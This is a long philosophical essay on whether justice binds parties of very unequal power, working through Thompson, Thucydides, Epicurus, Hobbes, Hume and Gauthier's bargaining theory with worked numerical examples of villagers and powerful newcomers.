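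Suppose God commands the Hebrews not to kill any reasonable creature. The command protects a visiting Martian, but it is not addressed to Martians, who would learn of it only as an anthropologist might. Thompson thinks the Martian is in the position of a rare bird protected by environmental legislation. A Hebrew who killed him would break the law without wronging him under it. The same would be true if God had separately given the Martians a command with the same content, because each side would be obeying its own law, even though the two laws happened to match.

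Thompson makes a similar point about two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the Schlombards, whose systems of contract are identical by coincidence. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet in the mountains, go through the songs, dances and handshakes, and part, each believing that the other has taken on an obligation. Thompson holds that they have made no contract, because one had Lombard law in mind and the other Schlombard law, and neither law covers them both.

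A shared practice would meet Thompson's requirement, because people who grow up in it learn the matching thoughts from a common source. He takes this to be Hume's view. But a practice joins only those who take part in it, and outsiders must depend on benevolence. A benevolent person might kill several stubborn outsiders to bring a more advanced way of life to their more numerous compatriots. Thompson thinks we can't accept this, because we believe the killer would wrong those outsiders just as he would wrong a neighbour.

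A shared life form, by which Thompson means roughly a species, includes strangers. Humans normally develop hands, and perhaps they also normally develop the ability to recognise each other's claims. If so, two strangers have matching thoughts because they share a nature, whatever their customs. Thompson attributes this view to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, and more recently to the philosopher Philippa Foot.

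One difficulty for the life-form view is explaining how anyone could know what human nature requires. According to a story in the disputed memoirs of the composer Dmitri Shostakovich, Stalin had the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine shot. Thompson is sure that this wronged every one of them. On the life-form view, his conviction is implicitly about human nature, but he didn't reach it by studying humans the way doctors study the liver. The view's defenders need to explain how members of a species could know such things about it from the inside.

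The life-form view also excludes rational beings of other species. Basing justice on shared reason would include them, but reason could have arisen separately on Earth and on Mars, and then any match between human and Martian ideas of justice would be as accidental as the one in the Alps. Some reasoners might never form the idea of owing anything to anyone. Thompson sees a possible solution in Kant's belief that a single law of reason is present in all reasoners, even those who are not yet aware of it. He admits that he can oppose this belief only with "a mild naturalism", but he finds the belief too extraordinary to accept easily.

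Thompson's argument depends on the premise that agreement without a common origin is an accident. But mathematicians on two planets that have never been in contact might both prove that there is no largest prime number, and their agreement would not be a coincidence, because the same reasoning would lead both of them to it. Thompson would reply that a prime number, like a lake, doesn't depend on anyone's recognising it, whereas a right does. This reply is convincing for contracts but less so for killing. If the Schlombard pushed the Lombard off the mountain, few people would want to know whether their two peoples' ideas of murder had a common source before deciding that the Schlombard had wronged him.

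### A stranger of another kind

Suppose again that the newcomers across the river are Martians who want the grain for building material. They reason as well as the villagers do, and they make promises, owe debts and raise complaints among themselves. If they take the grain, do they wrong the villagers?

A Stoic would say that justice binds the Martians. Aristotle's remark about the slave suggests the same, since the Martians could share in a law or make an agreement. His remark about the gods would not excuse them, because they are not self-sufficient if they have come for the grain.

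On the life-form view, the Martians do not wrong the villagers, at least when they first meet, and the villagers would be equally free in how they treat the Martians. A villager could take a Martian's payment to guide him through the marsh and then abandon him there, and this would be no more a breach of contract than what happened in the Alps. Thompson grants that a defender of the view can say that virtues other than justice might protect both groups, and that a shared practice could later join the two.

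Neither reply does much to protect the villagers. If justice requires a shared practice, the stronger party can avoid it by refusing to take part in one, and Martians could take the villagers' grain without injustice as long as they never responded to them. If benevolence is the villagers' only protection, benevolent Martians might kill three of them to improve life for the rest. Thompson rejected Hume's view because it allowed humans to do this to each other. He acknowledges the parallel but answers that the twentieth century has shown how wrong such killing is among humans, while our intuitions about Martians come only from science fiction. Those intuitions may well be less reliable. But the twentieth century seems to have shown that people must not be used to carry out someone else's improvements, and this has little to do with whether the killer belongs to their species.

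Thompson's other imaginary strangers, the inhabitants of the planet Twin Earth, are a still greater problem for the life-form view. They are exactly like us in body and mind but have a separate origin. Thompson counts them as a different life form because he holds that a natural life form depends on a single line of descent. Yet they are our equals by nature. If justice holds only within a life form, then natural equality is not enough for it, and a visitor from Twin Earth could starve the village without wronging anyone there. A defender could define kinds by constitution instead of descent, which would include the visitor. But common descent made the agreement between human strangers more than an accident, and without it the life-form view has the same difficulty as the appeal to reason.

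Two parties plausibly still need some common understanding before they can make or break an agreement. A stranger of another kind may take years to learn what villagers mean by a pile of stones, though he could probably see much sooner that they will starve without their grain. His kind may be a reasonable guide to how much he can learn. But if he has already learned what the stones mean, his being of another kind no longer seems a reason to think he can't wrong the villagers.

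## Justice among those able to harm one another

The newcomers across the river may be as human as the villagers and still be able to take the grain at no risk. Some writers have thought that this difference in power matters because justice requires parties who can do each other serious harm. On their view, a common nature is neither enough for justice nor strictly necessary.

### The Athenians at Melos

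In 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, an Athenian fleet landed on Melos, a small island whose people had tried to stay neutral. The Athenian historian Thucydides presented the talks between the Athenian envoys and the Melian leaders as a dialogue, though nobody knows how close it is to what they said. The envoys asked the Melians not to argue about justice. They said that people settle questions of justice only when each side can put equal pressure on the other, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it.

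The Athenians and Melians were both Greek, so the Athenians could hardly have appealed to a difference in nature. They also didn't claim that conquering Melos would be just. They may have meant that nothing is just or unjust between parties of very unequal power, or only that the strong never listen when the weak complain of injustice. If they meant the latter, Melos could still have had a valid complaint.

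The Melians replied that fairness was in Athens' own interest, because Athens might lose one day and would then want other people to care about it. The envoys said they would take that risk. When the Melians refused to submit, the Athenians besieged the city, killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children. About ten years later, Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet. According to the historian Xenophon, the people of Athens lay awake that night, afraid that they would now suffer what they had done to Melos.

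The Melians' argument is good against anyone whose superiority may end. It has little force against newcomers who will be gone in a week, and none against a superior being whose power will never end.

### Agreements not to harm

The philosopher Epicurus, who taught in Athens about a century later, offered a reason why justice might depend on power. In a translation posted on EpicureanFriends, an online forum, he calls natural justice "a pledge of mutual advantage", by which people agree not to harm one another. He held that justice doesn't exist apart from such agreements, so nothing is just or unjust for animals, which can't make them, or for peoples who can't or won't.

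Being able to do harm is therefore not sufficient. A lion can harm a shepherd, but it can't agree to stop. Excluding peoples who won't agree has larger consequences, because a party can then put itself outside justice by refusing. If two strong peoples refuse, each loses its protection from the other, but the newcomers would lose nothing by refusing.

Epicurus also thought that a just law stops being just if circumstances change so that it no longer benefits people in their dealings with each other. Suppose the village and the newcomers were once equally well armed and swore to leave each other's stores alone. If the newcomers later acquired weapons that nobody could resist, the oath would no longer benefit them. By Epicurus's reasoning, it would apparently lapse, and the newcomers would do no injustice by ignoring it. An agreement between equals would then do little to protect whichever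 party later became weaker.

He did warn wrongdoers that they can never be sure of escaping punishment, even if they have escaped a thousand times. He thought injustice was bad for the person who commits it only because of the fear of punishment. That fear might deter a thief in a city, but the newcomers have nobody to fear.

### Hobbes on the weakest and the strongest

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the most systematic version of the view in *Leviathan* (1651). He began from the claim that people are naturally equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the strongest has to sleep, and the weakest can kill him by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. The equality Hobbes called natural is an equality of power.

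Hobbes argued that this equality leads to war. People with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two people want the same thing, they become enemies. Without a common power to keep them in awe, each has a reason to strike first. In this condition everyone has a right to everything, but this means only that nobody does wrong by taking something, and others have no duty to let him take it.

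Nothing is unjust in this condition either, because Hobbes defined injustice as the breaking of a covenant, an agreement that relies on trust. Such agreements are void as long as either side has good reason to fear that the other won't keep them. Justice begins only when people escape from war by giving up their right to everything, provided that others do the same, and by setting up a sovereign who can punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

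Hobbes also thought that people should acknowledge one another as equals, whether or not they are equal by nature. If they are equal, they should admit it. If they aren't, they still think they are and will make peace only on equal terms. On this argument, people should accept equal standing because they need peace, so a being that didn't need peace with us would have no reason to accept it.

Hobbes thought people can't make covenants with beasts, because beasts don't understand speech and so can neither accept a right nor transfer one. He thought people can't make a covenant with God directly either, because they can't know whether God has accepted it unless he speaks to someone on their behalf.

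### A right to rule from irresistible power

Hobbes held that God has the right to rule human beings and make them suffer because his power is irresistible, not because he created them. Montesquieu, by contrast, would later say that a created being ought to remain dependent on its creator. In Hobbes's account, everyone originally had a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. Human beings gave up that right because none of them could enforce it. If one man's power had been irresistible, Hobbes wrote, he would have had no reason to give up that right and could have ruled the others as he saw fit.

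Hobbes applied the argument to an imaginary man, so it doesn't depend on anything about God except his irresistible power. Any being that nobody could resist would keep the original right to everything. It could empty the villagers' barns, and they couldn't accuse it of injustice, because it would never have made a covenant with them. The German philosopher Leibniz objected that an all-powerful evil being would still be unjust.

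It is less clear what the villagers would owe such a being. As Hobbes used the word "right", a right to rule doesn't imply a duty to obey. In the earlier *De Cive*, he traced the duty to obey God to human weakness, since those who see that they can't resist have to submit. But he also held that a captive in chains owes his captor nothing and may kill him if he gets the chance. A captive has a duty to obey only if he has promised obedience in return for his life and some liberty.

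The captive in chains can't resist either, so Hobbes has to explain how he differs from someone facing God. Perhaps the difference is that chains can break, whereas God's power can't fail. The villagers would then owe obedience to a superior being only if its power was irresistible, and a villager who discovered a weakness in it would learn that he had never owed it obedience. Because this duty would depend on being unable to resist, it looks much more like prudence.

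### Hume's circumstances of justice

Hume agreed that justice would have no force in a war of everyone against everyone, though he doubted that people had ever lived like that, since they are born into families. He argued that rules of justice, especially rules about property, get all their authority from being useful to society rather than from covenants. To show this, he imagined conditions in which these rules would be useless and asked whether they would still bind anyone.

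Hume argued that by making justice totally useless, "you thereby totally destroy its essence". If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours, just as nobody now claims the air. If people cared about others as much as about themselves, they would need no fences or promises, and Hume thought that close families already come near to this. At the other extreme, people in a shipwreck or a starving city may seize whatever will keep them alive, and a good man who falls among ruffians may pick up any sword he finds, whoever owns it.

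Ordinary life is somewhere in between. Goods are scarce, but people can produce more by working. They favour themselves and their friends, but they can see the advantages of fair rules. Philosophers call such conditions the circumstances of justice, a phrase John Rawls popularised when he adapted Hume's list for his own theory.

These examples work best for property. Even in a land of plenty, one man could break another's arm, and the abundance would hardly excuse him. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, argues that scarcity and limited generosity are conditions only for justice about property, and that Hume had other conditions for other rules. In one of Hume's examples, two farmers whose crops ripen a day apart would both gain by helping each other, but the one who helps first can't be sure that the other will return the favour. Promises solve this problem, which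 arises partly because people can't see each other's intentions. A superior being that could see the farmers' intentions might not need promises from them, but it might well have to make promises to them.

### Creatures who cannot resist

Hume next imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property that we had to respect. If we wanted something of theirs, they would have to hand it over at once. Our permission would be "the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". He would not call this relationship society, because society needs "a degree of equality", and here one side would only command and the other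 only obey.

Hume gives the same reason here as he did for abundance and shipwrecks. Using our power over the creatures would never inconvenience us, so rules restraining us would be useless.

In a land of plenty, rules of property would be useless to everyone, but a rule against taking the creatures' food would greatly help the creatures, even if it were useless to us. Hume can ignore this benefit only if the creatures don't belong to the public whose good justice serves. He seems to leave them out because they are too weak to form a society with us, which comes close to assuming what he needed to prove.

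Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, points out that Hume thought people first adopt rules of justice out of self-interest but come to value them for the good of society. If the good of society justifies the rules, it is even harder to see why the good of rational creatures who live among us should count for nothing.

Cruise tries to avoid the difficulty by denying that strength was Hume's point. Many animals are stronger than we are, yet Hume put animals in the same position as the creatures. Hume also imagined people who could each survive and reproduce alone, and thought they would be incapable of justice. Cruise infers that justice requires interdependence, so it has no place where nobody needs anyone else or where only one side could gain from dealing with the other.

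The solitary beings are good evidence for this reading. But Hume's creatures have something to offer us, because they follow orders and give up whatever we want. A farmer with servants like these might depend on them for every meal, yet he could ignore their claims because they couldn't refuse to work. So the creatures' exclusion from justice is hard to explain without mentioning their weakness.

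Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, takes the relevant equality to be the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. She calls this a "modified Hobbesian condition", which Hume had not included in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. But people can have rights under rules they had no part in making, as children do, so the strong could agree among themselves that the creatures should have property. Baier suggests that Hume is most charitably read as warning that the weak can't depend on such an agreement. This reading makes his claim easier to accept, but the claim is then about what the strong are likely to do and doesn't settle what they owe the weak.

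Resentment raises another difficulty. To resent something seems to involve thinking it unjust, so a creature that resents us already believes it has a claim on us. Cruise traces this objection to Thomas Reid, another eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume could reply that resentment is only a wish to see whoever hurt you suffer, which requires no idea of justice. But wasps make people feel the effects of something like that wish when they sting whoever disturbs their nest, and nobody thinks this brings wasps within justice.

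Resentment may also matter apart from its effects on the strong. Taylor (2019), in *Resentment, Sympathy, and Indignation*, argues that resentment helps deter injuries and preserve human dignity. The creatures' resentment couldn't deter anyone, but it might still be how they kept believing that they deserved better.

### Animals, American Indians and women

Hume thought that humans are clearly in this position toward animals. He then gave two human examples, which fit less well. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to American Indians. He also wrote that in many nations men keep women in a similar slavery and don't let them own property. He thought that men acting together are strong enough to maintain this tyranny, but that women can usually break up the alliance by their "insinuation, address, and charms", and so win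 a share in the rights of society.

Baier believes that Hume was thinking about women when he described the creatures, and that this is why he added equality to his conditions. Hume had discussed in the *Treatise* the extra duties of chastity and modesty that society imposes on women, so it was natural to wonder next whether women had any part in the conventions that imposed those duties.

Limongi gives the three examples equal importance and reads them as degrees of exclusion. She argues that none of them quite matches the imagined creatures, because we can't live among beings with feelings without sharing some of what they feel. Animals are closest to the creatures, American Indians are in between, and women are furthest from them. The boundaries of justice can therefore widen as people live together and learn to feel for each other. On her reading, women won their place and were not simply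 let in by men. She recalls Hume's story of Scythian women who found their husbands drunk, chained them up and put out their eyes. Hume called this barbarous, but he blamed men for abusing their authority and remarked that tyrants produce rebels.

Hume says that justice spreads as separate societies begin to deal with one another for mutual advantage, so Limongi's reading suits the passage. On that reading, though, those outside must also find a way to influence the people in charge. Yet a woman who had no charm, or whose husband never noticed her feelings, would seem to have just as good a claim to her own money.

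Hume's remark that Europeans "imagine" themselves so far above American Indians suggests that they were mistaken, which is also a problem for his view. If justice depends on power, their mistake must have been to underestimate the Indians' ability to resist. But then an army that crushed all resistance would have made their belief true. If the Europeans were wrong for some other reason, a people can have claims of justice without being able to enforce them.

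### What humanity would protect

A defender of Hume could reply that our humanity would still protect the creatures. But in Hume's own example, the Europeans threw off humanity along with justice. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) argues that humanity is better than nothing but not enough. On Hume's account, people feel humanity toward everyone but mostly act on it for their family and friends. He thought that parents have a duty to care for their children and that the rich have a duty to share what they don't need, but he did not require people to help everyone who needs it. Gentle treatment also leaves the creatures as powerless as before, and gives their interests no priority when these conflict with ours.

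Cruise answers that duties of humanity can be quite strict. On his reading of Hume, we are morally obliged to do something if, considering the matter impartially, we would disapprove of failing to do it. We would certainly disapprove of torturing the creatures for fun. This is a fair reply to the charge that Hume would permit any cruelty. But a strict duty may still not be a directed duty, owed to the creatures themselves. They might have no say over it and no right to refuse what we did for their good.

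The philosopher Michael Ridge built an objection on this. According to a summary of his talk *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism* (2011), Hume's best reply to his critics commits him to "an odious form of paternalism". Zagorac reports Ridge's example of humans on a spaceship who find rational beings whose planet is about to suffer an ecological disaster. The humans can take them to another planet where they would live equally well. The beings understand the danger but refuse to go, so the humans, acting entirely out of kindness, move them by force. Anyone who thinks the humans wronged these beings must think the beings had a claim to decide for themselves.

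Pollock (2016) replies that Hume excluded the creatures because they can't feel "the pain of dependence", the unease of depending completely on someone more powerful. Beings who can feel it have reason to resent being left out of justice. The creatures can't, so they wouldn't think anyone had wronged them by overruling their wishes. Pollock concludes that this paternalism is not objectionable.

This reply doesn't fit Hume's text very well. Hume said the creatures couldn't make us feel the effects of their resentment, which suggests they feel resentment, and Baier takes him to mean that they resent their position. It also isn't obvious that contentment removes a claim. Someone raised from birth to let others run his life might not mind it, but he could still have a claim to run it himself.

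### Humans in the creatures' place

Zagorac also reports that the political philosopher Brian Barry reversed Hume's case by imagining humans meeting a species with far more advanced technology. Suppose a superior being settles among the villagers, and nothing they do could ever trouble it. They would then be in much the same position as Hume's creatures. They would keep their houses and winter grain only as long as the being let them, and it could take either without injustice.

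Barry thought that on Hume's view justice would also end immediately among the humans themselves, which seems too strong. Hume denied the creatures any property "exclusive of such arbitrary lords", which probably means property that the lords would have to respect. Jonathan Bennett reads the passage this way in *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals*, his modern-English version of Hume's book, and adds that the creatures might have rights in relation to one another. The villagers would still need rules about who could plant which field. These rules would lose their point only if the being took so much that the villagers were left like the people of Hume's starving city.

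The villagers' only protection against the being itself would be its humanity, if it had any. Hume thought humanity was part of human nature and depended on sympathy, by which we come to share what others feel. A superior being might have no sympathy, or might feel as little for us as most people feel for fish. The villagers could call it inhumane, and any impartial human would agree. But Hume based moral obligations on feelings, and it is hard to see how he could show that a being without those feelings was obliged to be gentle. A kind being would be much better to live with, but it might still move the whole village to a safer valley over everyone's objections.

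If Pollock is right, humans would be in a better position than Hume's creatures, because many of us would find complete dependence painful and have reason to resent our exclusion. But Hume's stated reason for excluding the creatures was that rules restraining the strong would be useless. Our unhappiness would not make such rules any more useful to a being that our resentment could never inconvenience.

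The villagers would owe the being very little. If no rules of justice hold between them, they do it no injustice when they hide grain from it or break a promise to it. Hobbes thought that the weak have a duty to obey irresistible power, whereas Hume described the creatures' obedience without saying that they owed it. If the villagers learned how to hurt the being, they might have a duty of humanity not to do so.

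Hume's creatures are an extreme case, because they can't resist at all. The villagers can't fight the newcomers, but one of them could burn the barns and the grain in them before the newcomers arrived. If the newcomers want the grain, this gives them a reason to negotiate. Philosophers such as David Gauthier have tried to work out what terms rational bargainers would accept. But it is hard to believe that the villagers' claim to their grain begins only when one of them is able to destroy it.

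## Bargaining between very unequal parties

A villager can bargain by offering to mend nets or guide strangers through a marsh, as well as by threatening to burn the barns. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier developed the most influential modern version of mutual advantage theory, which bases justice on the gains from cooperation. To apply the theory to very unequal parties, suppose that the newcomers across the river have decided to stay. They could still take whatever they like, but they would produce more with the villagers' help.

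### Why self-interested people would accept constraints

Gauthier assumed that each person tries to satisfy his own preferences as far as possible, not that people are kind or fair. He asked why such a person would accept a rule that sometimes stops him. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) gives the example of several factories that share the same air. Each owner saves money by releasing smoke, whatever the others do, but the smoke costs the owners more in total than cleaner disposal would. If they all switched, and those who gained most compensated any who would otherwise lose, every owner would be better off.

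The owners therefore have to agree on terms and then keep to them. But each owner would do best if the others stopped releasing smoke and he carried on. Gauthier argued that rational people would solve this problem by becoming constrained maximizers, who keep fair agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when they would gain by cheating. They would do better overall than people who cheat whenever they can, because others would trust them.

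Many commentators doubt this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*. If self-interest kept people from cooperating before they agreed, it seems likely to tempt them to break the agreement afterwards. The solution also requires people to be fairly good at telling who is trustworthy, since someone who only seemed trustworthy could be trusted and still profit from cheating.

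### Dividing the gains

The parties also have to choose among the many agreements that would leave them all better off. Gauthier compared these agreements by how much each party has to give up, measured as a proportion of what it could have gained:

relative concession = (best claim − share) / (best claim − disagreement payoff)

A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if there is no agreement. Its best claim is the most it could get while leaving the other party no worse off than without an agreement. Its relative concession ranges from 0, if it gets its best claim, to 1, if it gains nothing from the deal. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, selects the agreement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

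Working alone, the villagers make 2 units each season and the newcomers make 90, but together they make 100. The newcomers won't accept less than 90, so the villagers can claim at most 10. The villagers won't accept less than 2, so the newcomers can claim at most 98. If the villagers get 6 and the newcomers get 94, the villagers' relative concession is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or one half, and the newcomers' is (98 − 94)/(98 − 90), also one half. Any other division of the 100 would make one group's relative concession more than one half, so the rule gives the villagers 6 and the newcomers 94.

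The villagers end up with three times what they could make alone, while the newcomers (B) gain about 4 per cent. B's much greater productivity entitles it to its first 90 units, but not to a larger share of the extra 8, which neither party could produce without the other.

Gauthier argued for the rule on the grounds that equally rational people must reason alike. No agreement is possible unless somebody concedes at least as much as the rule requires. If it were irrational for one party to concede that much, it would be irrational for everyone, and they would all lose the gains from agreement. But nobody has a reason to concede more than an agreement requires.

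This argument seems to assume that equally rational parties are equally able to wait for a better offer. If the talks fail, B still has 90 and can wait for years, while A has 2, which may not last the winter. B could offer A 2.5, and a hungry A might accept without reasoning any worse than B. The equal division is therefore easier to defend as fair than as a prediction of what such unequal parties would agree to.

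Gauthier later stopped treating the problem as one of bargaining. In a 2013 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he argued that people who wanted to waste none of the benefits of cooperation would make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. In this example the result is still 6 and 94, because each party gets half of what it could have gained.

### Where the bargaining starts

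So far, the disagreement payoffs have been what each party makes alone. But B is strong enough to seize A's land and tools. Suppose B could then make 97 by itself, minus the amount c it would lose by fighting. B would get more from seizing them than from the fair bargain whenever c is below 3.

B might not have to fight, since it could bargain by threatening seizure. A's disagreement payoff would then be 0 and B's would be 97 − c, so together they would gain only 3 + c by agreeing. If they split this gain equally, A would get (3 + c)/2.

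| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 2 | 90 |
| They bargain from what each makes alone | 6 | 94 |
| B seizes A's resources | 0 | 97 − c |
| They bargain under threat of seizure | (3 + c)/2 | 98.5 − c/2 |

If fighting costs nothing, A gets 1.5, which is less than it had before B arrived. Accepting would still be rational, because A would otherwise get nothing. The threat of seizure also affects the terms even when B would prefer the fair bargain to a fight. If c is 5, seizure would bring B only 92, but that is still more than the 90 it makes alone, so A has to expect an attack if the talks fail. Bargaining with that attack as the fallback gives A 4 and B 96.

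Rawls described the principle behind such outcomes as "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier meant *Morals by Agreement* to avoid it. He rejected the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start bargaining from whatever people would have if they dealt with each other without cooperating, since some of them might have got it by force. He also rejected the game theorist John Harsanyi's proposal to start from threats. *Providing for Rights*, a commentary on the book, points out that earlier robberies can make it rational to accept an agreement that hardly anyone would call just.

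Gauthier's own starting point excludes anything a party has gained by making others worse off. He called this condition the Lockean proviso, after John Locke's view that people who take land for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that the proviso allows one party to worsen another's situation only when it must do so to avoid worsening its own. B has worsened A's situation if A ends up with less than A could have expected in B's absence. A would have had 2, so the bargaining has to start with A at 2.

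The proviso prohibits making others worse off, but it doesn't require anyone to make them better off. If a flood ruined the villagers' crop, the newcomers could refuse to sell them food and let them starve without violating the proviso.

The comparison with absence also raises a problem about land. If the newcomers had never come, the villagers would have their field and their grain, so taking either makes the villagers worse off. But if the villagers had never existed, the newcomers could have farmed the field themselves, and perhaps grown much more on it. By the same test, the villagers seem to make the newcomers worse off by fencing the field. It may be impossible to leave enough and as good for a party that can use everything. The grain is a clearer case, because it wouldn't exist without the villagers.

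### Whether the proviso can bind a party that loses by it

In his 1979 paper, Gauthier thought he needed the proviso but had no proof that rational people must accept it. He imagined two islands whose peoples have never met. The Purple People have an ideally just society, while the Green People have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. The Purples discover the Greens and realise they could wipe them out without risking serious retaliation.

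Some Purples want to give up their comfortable lives to rescue the Greens. Others propose to trade with them on mutually beneficial terms. A third group would leave them alone because such an unequal relationship would cause too much strain. A fourth group, whom Gauthier called Hobbists, point out that whatever the Greens do, the Purples would gain most by killing them and taking their island. Gauthier thought this would be wrong even if the Purples had no feelings for the Greens. But he admitted that without something like the proviso he could see "no defense against the Hobbist".

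By 1986 Gauthier had an argument for the proviso, quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009). If you seize what I have made and then offer me a deal, he writes, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." A stronger party that wants willing partners therefore has to start bargaining from holdings they can accept.

This argument is good when coercion takes a lot of resources. Suppose again that B would lose 5 by fighting. Under threat, A agrees to take 4 and leave B 96, but then works slowly and hides the tools. If B has to spend more than 2 on guards, it ends up with less than the 94 it would have got from the fair bargain. Seizure would also leave B with less, only 92, so B has a selfish reason to respect the proviso.

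But if B loses nothing by fighting, it gets 97 by seizure. A's unwillingness to work then gives B a reason to do without A rather than offer it better terms. The argument therefore applies to B only when the two are roughly equal in power, as Hobbes and Hume also required. It doesn't help the Greens, since the Purples want the Greens' island and have no use for their compliance.

A defender could reply that B needs other strong parties to trust it, and that they won't trust a known robber. But B could make a habit of robbing only the weak. Other strong parties would then have little reason to worry unless they expected to become weak.

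Some defenders of the theory argue that being rational already commits people to bargaining from equal positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Thrasher objects that this is a substantive assumption such a theory isn't entitled to make. Gauthier's bargainers know how strong they are, so B would have to ignore an advantage it knows it has.

*Getting the Baseline Right* (2016), also by a contractarian, rejects Gauthier's starting point. It argues that it is irrational to comply with terms that leave you worse off than you would be without an agreement, and that what would have happened if the parties had never met doesn't matter. It adds that the difference is often a matter of life and death, as it would be for the Greens.

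This seems right about what self-interest recommends, which is why self-interest is a poor basis for A's claims. If B must respect the proviso even when doing so leaves it worse off, something other than mutual advantage makes seizure unjust. But if B may ignore the proviso in that case, a party can exempt itself from justice by becoming strong enough.

### Dealings that continue

B may have more reason for restraint if it expects to deal with A every season. Suppose B can seize A's stores once, after which A refuses to work with it ever again. B gains 3 − c that season but loses 4 in each later season, when it makes 90 instead of 94.

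How much these later losses matter to B depends on its discount factor d, the value it now places on one unit next season. If d is 0.9, a unit next season is worth 0.9 now, a unit the season after is worth 0.81, and so on. These values add up to d/(1 − d), which is 9. B therefore does at least as well by keeping the bargain if

one-off gain from seizure ≤ d/(1 − d) × loss per season when cooperation ends

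With a loss of 4 and d at 0.9, the limit is 36. The most B can gain from seizure is 3, so it should keep the bargain. Now suppose B is just as patient but has found another way to do nearly all of A's work, so that it would lose only 0.1 a season without A. The limit then falls to 0.9, and B does better by seizing whenever it would lose less than 2.1 by fighting.

B also has less reason to keep the bargain if its dealings with A may end soon, because d is lower when any season could be the last. The original newcomers would be gone in a week, so they had almost no future dealings to lose.

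The calculation depends on A carrying out its threat to stop cooperating. A would then lose 4 of its 6 units a season, while B would lose 4 of its 94. After a hungry winter, A might well decide to work with B again, and B might foresee this.

The protection A gets from repeated dealings also depends on B being able to seize A's stores only once. If B could take the land and go on making 97 each season, it would have no later losses to weigh against the gain. Repeated dealings would then protect A only if holding the land reduced B's gains by more than 3 a season.

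### What a weaker party can still sell

The villagers may wonder what they could offer people who do everything better. The economist David Ricardo gave the classic answer in 1817 with his account of comparative advantage, which depends on what each party must give up to make something.

Suppose a villager can harvest 2 sacks of grain or mend 1 net in a day, while a newcomer can harvest 30 sacks or mend 10 nets. The newcomer is better at both, but he gives up 3 sacks for each net he mends, while the villager gives up only 2. If the villager mends nets and sells them to the newcomer for 2.5 sacks each, he earns half a sack more per day than he could by harvesting. The newcomer saves half a sack on each net compared with mending it himself.

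The two parties can gain from trade whenever their costs differ in this way, however large the gap between their abilities. Even if the newcomers invented a machine that mended nets almost for free, the villagers could trade them grain for nets instead. As long as the villagers keep their field and can refuse a bad price, trade can't leave them with less than they could make on their own.

However, this compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with theft. The newcomer gains half a sack a day by trading with the net-mender, but if he could get a whole sack a day from the villager's field, he would gain more by taking it. The gain from trade may also be too small to be worth the trouble. If the newcomer has to spend an hour explaining what he wants and checking the knots, he loses more than 3 sacks of harvesting to save half a sack.

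Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that a party can earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but many farmers stopped keeping them once the horses' work was worth less than their feed and pasture. The villagers have their own land, so they are safer than the horses as long as the newcomers let them keep it.

### Those with nothing to offer

Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves all animals and some humans outside the morality that rational people would agree on, because including them would not benefit the others. The theory doesn't deny that they suffer, but a person who accepts that a dog suffers and thinks he owes it nothing may treat it no better than one who thinks it is a machine. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* observes that the theory may nevertheless seem hardly worth attacking compared with older doctrines that animals are unconscious mechanisms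 or have no souls.

Eggers argues in *A challenge to contractarianism* that people who can't sign or understand a contract aren't excluded for that reason, because modern versions of the theory concern a purely hypothetical agreement that requires no express consent. An infant or a man in a coma could benefit from terms that others would rationally accept. But it is hard to explain why the others would accept terms that included someone who could neither help nor harm them.

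Defenders of the theory have tried to include more people. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute, or could with suitable help, so others gain by providing that help. For those who can't, he proposes an insurance scheme that would pay for a decent standard of care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that healthy people in this theory know they are healthy, so they wouldn't agree to equal premiums.

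Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that trust is a contribution. People who depend on others for care can choose to trust them, and widespread trust makes agreements easier to enforce. This may well be true among people who need each other's cooperation, but a party that can enforce its wishes without effort gains very little from trust.

Another proposal relies on what the contractors care about. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, argues that they can agree to norms that recognise the moral standing of some animals. Bob might agree to cooperate with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If Jane then hurt Rosko, she would wrong the dog as well as Bob. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, holds that contractors could also justify equal standing for human persons in some respects, and that contractarianism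 is more inclusive than Gauthier sometimes suggested.

The philosopher Julia Tanner objects that such standing depends on what the contractors happen to like. They might protect dogs but not rats, and dogs only when convenient. Gauthier also wanted the agreement to hold among people who took no interest in one another's welfare, and they would be even less likely to insist on protecting a dog.

A superior being might have as little to gain from the villagers as they have from rats. If it gained nothing from them, neither side could treat the other unjustly, much as Hume thought. But if the villagers had something to sell and the being dealt with them fairly, they would owe it honesty. If they agreed to take 6 units and secretly kept 8, they would treat the being unjustly, even though it could easily spare the extra 2.

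If one superior being grew fond of the villagers, it might refuse to deal with others of its kind unless they left the village alone. The villagers would then have the same protection as Rosko. But that protection might not cover the next village, and it could end if the being lost interest in the villagers.

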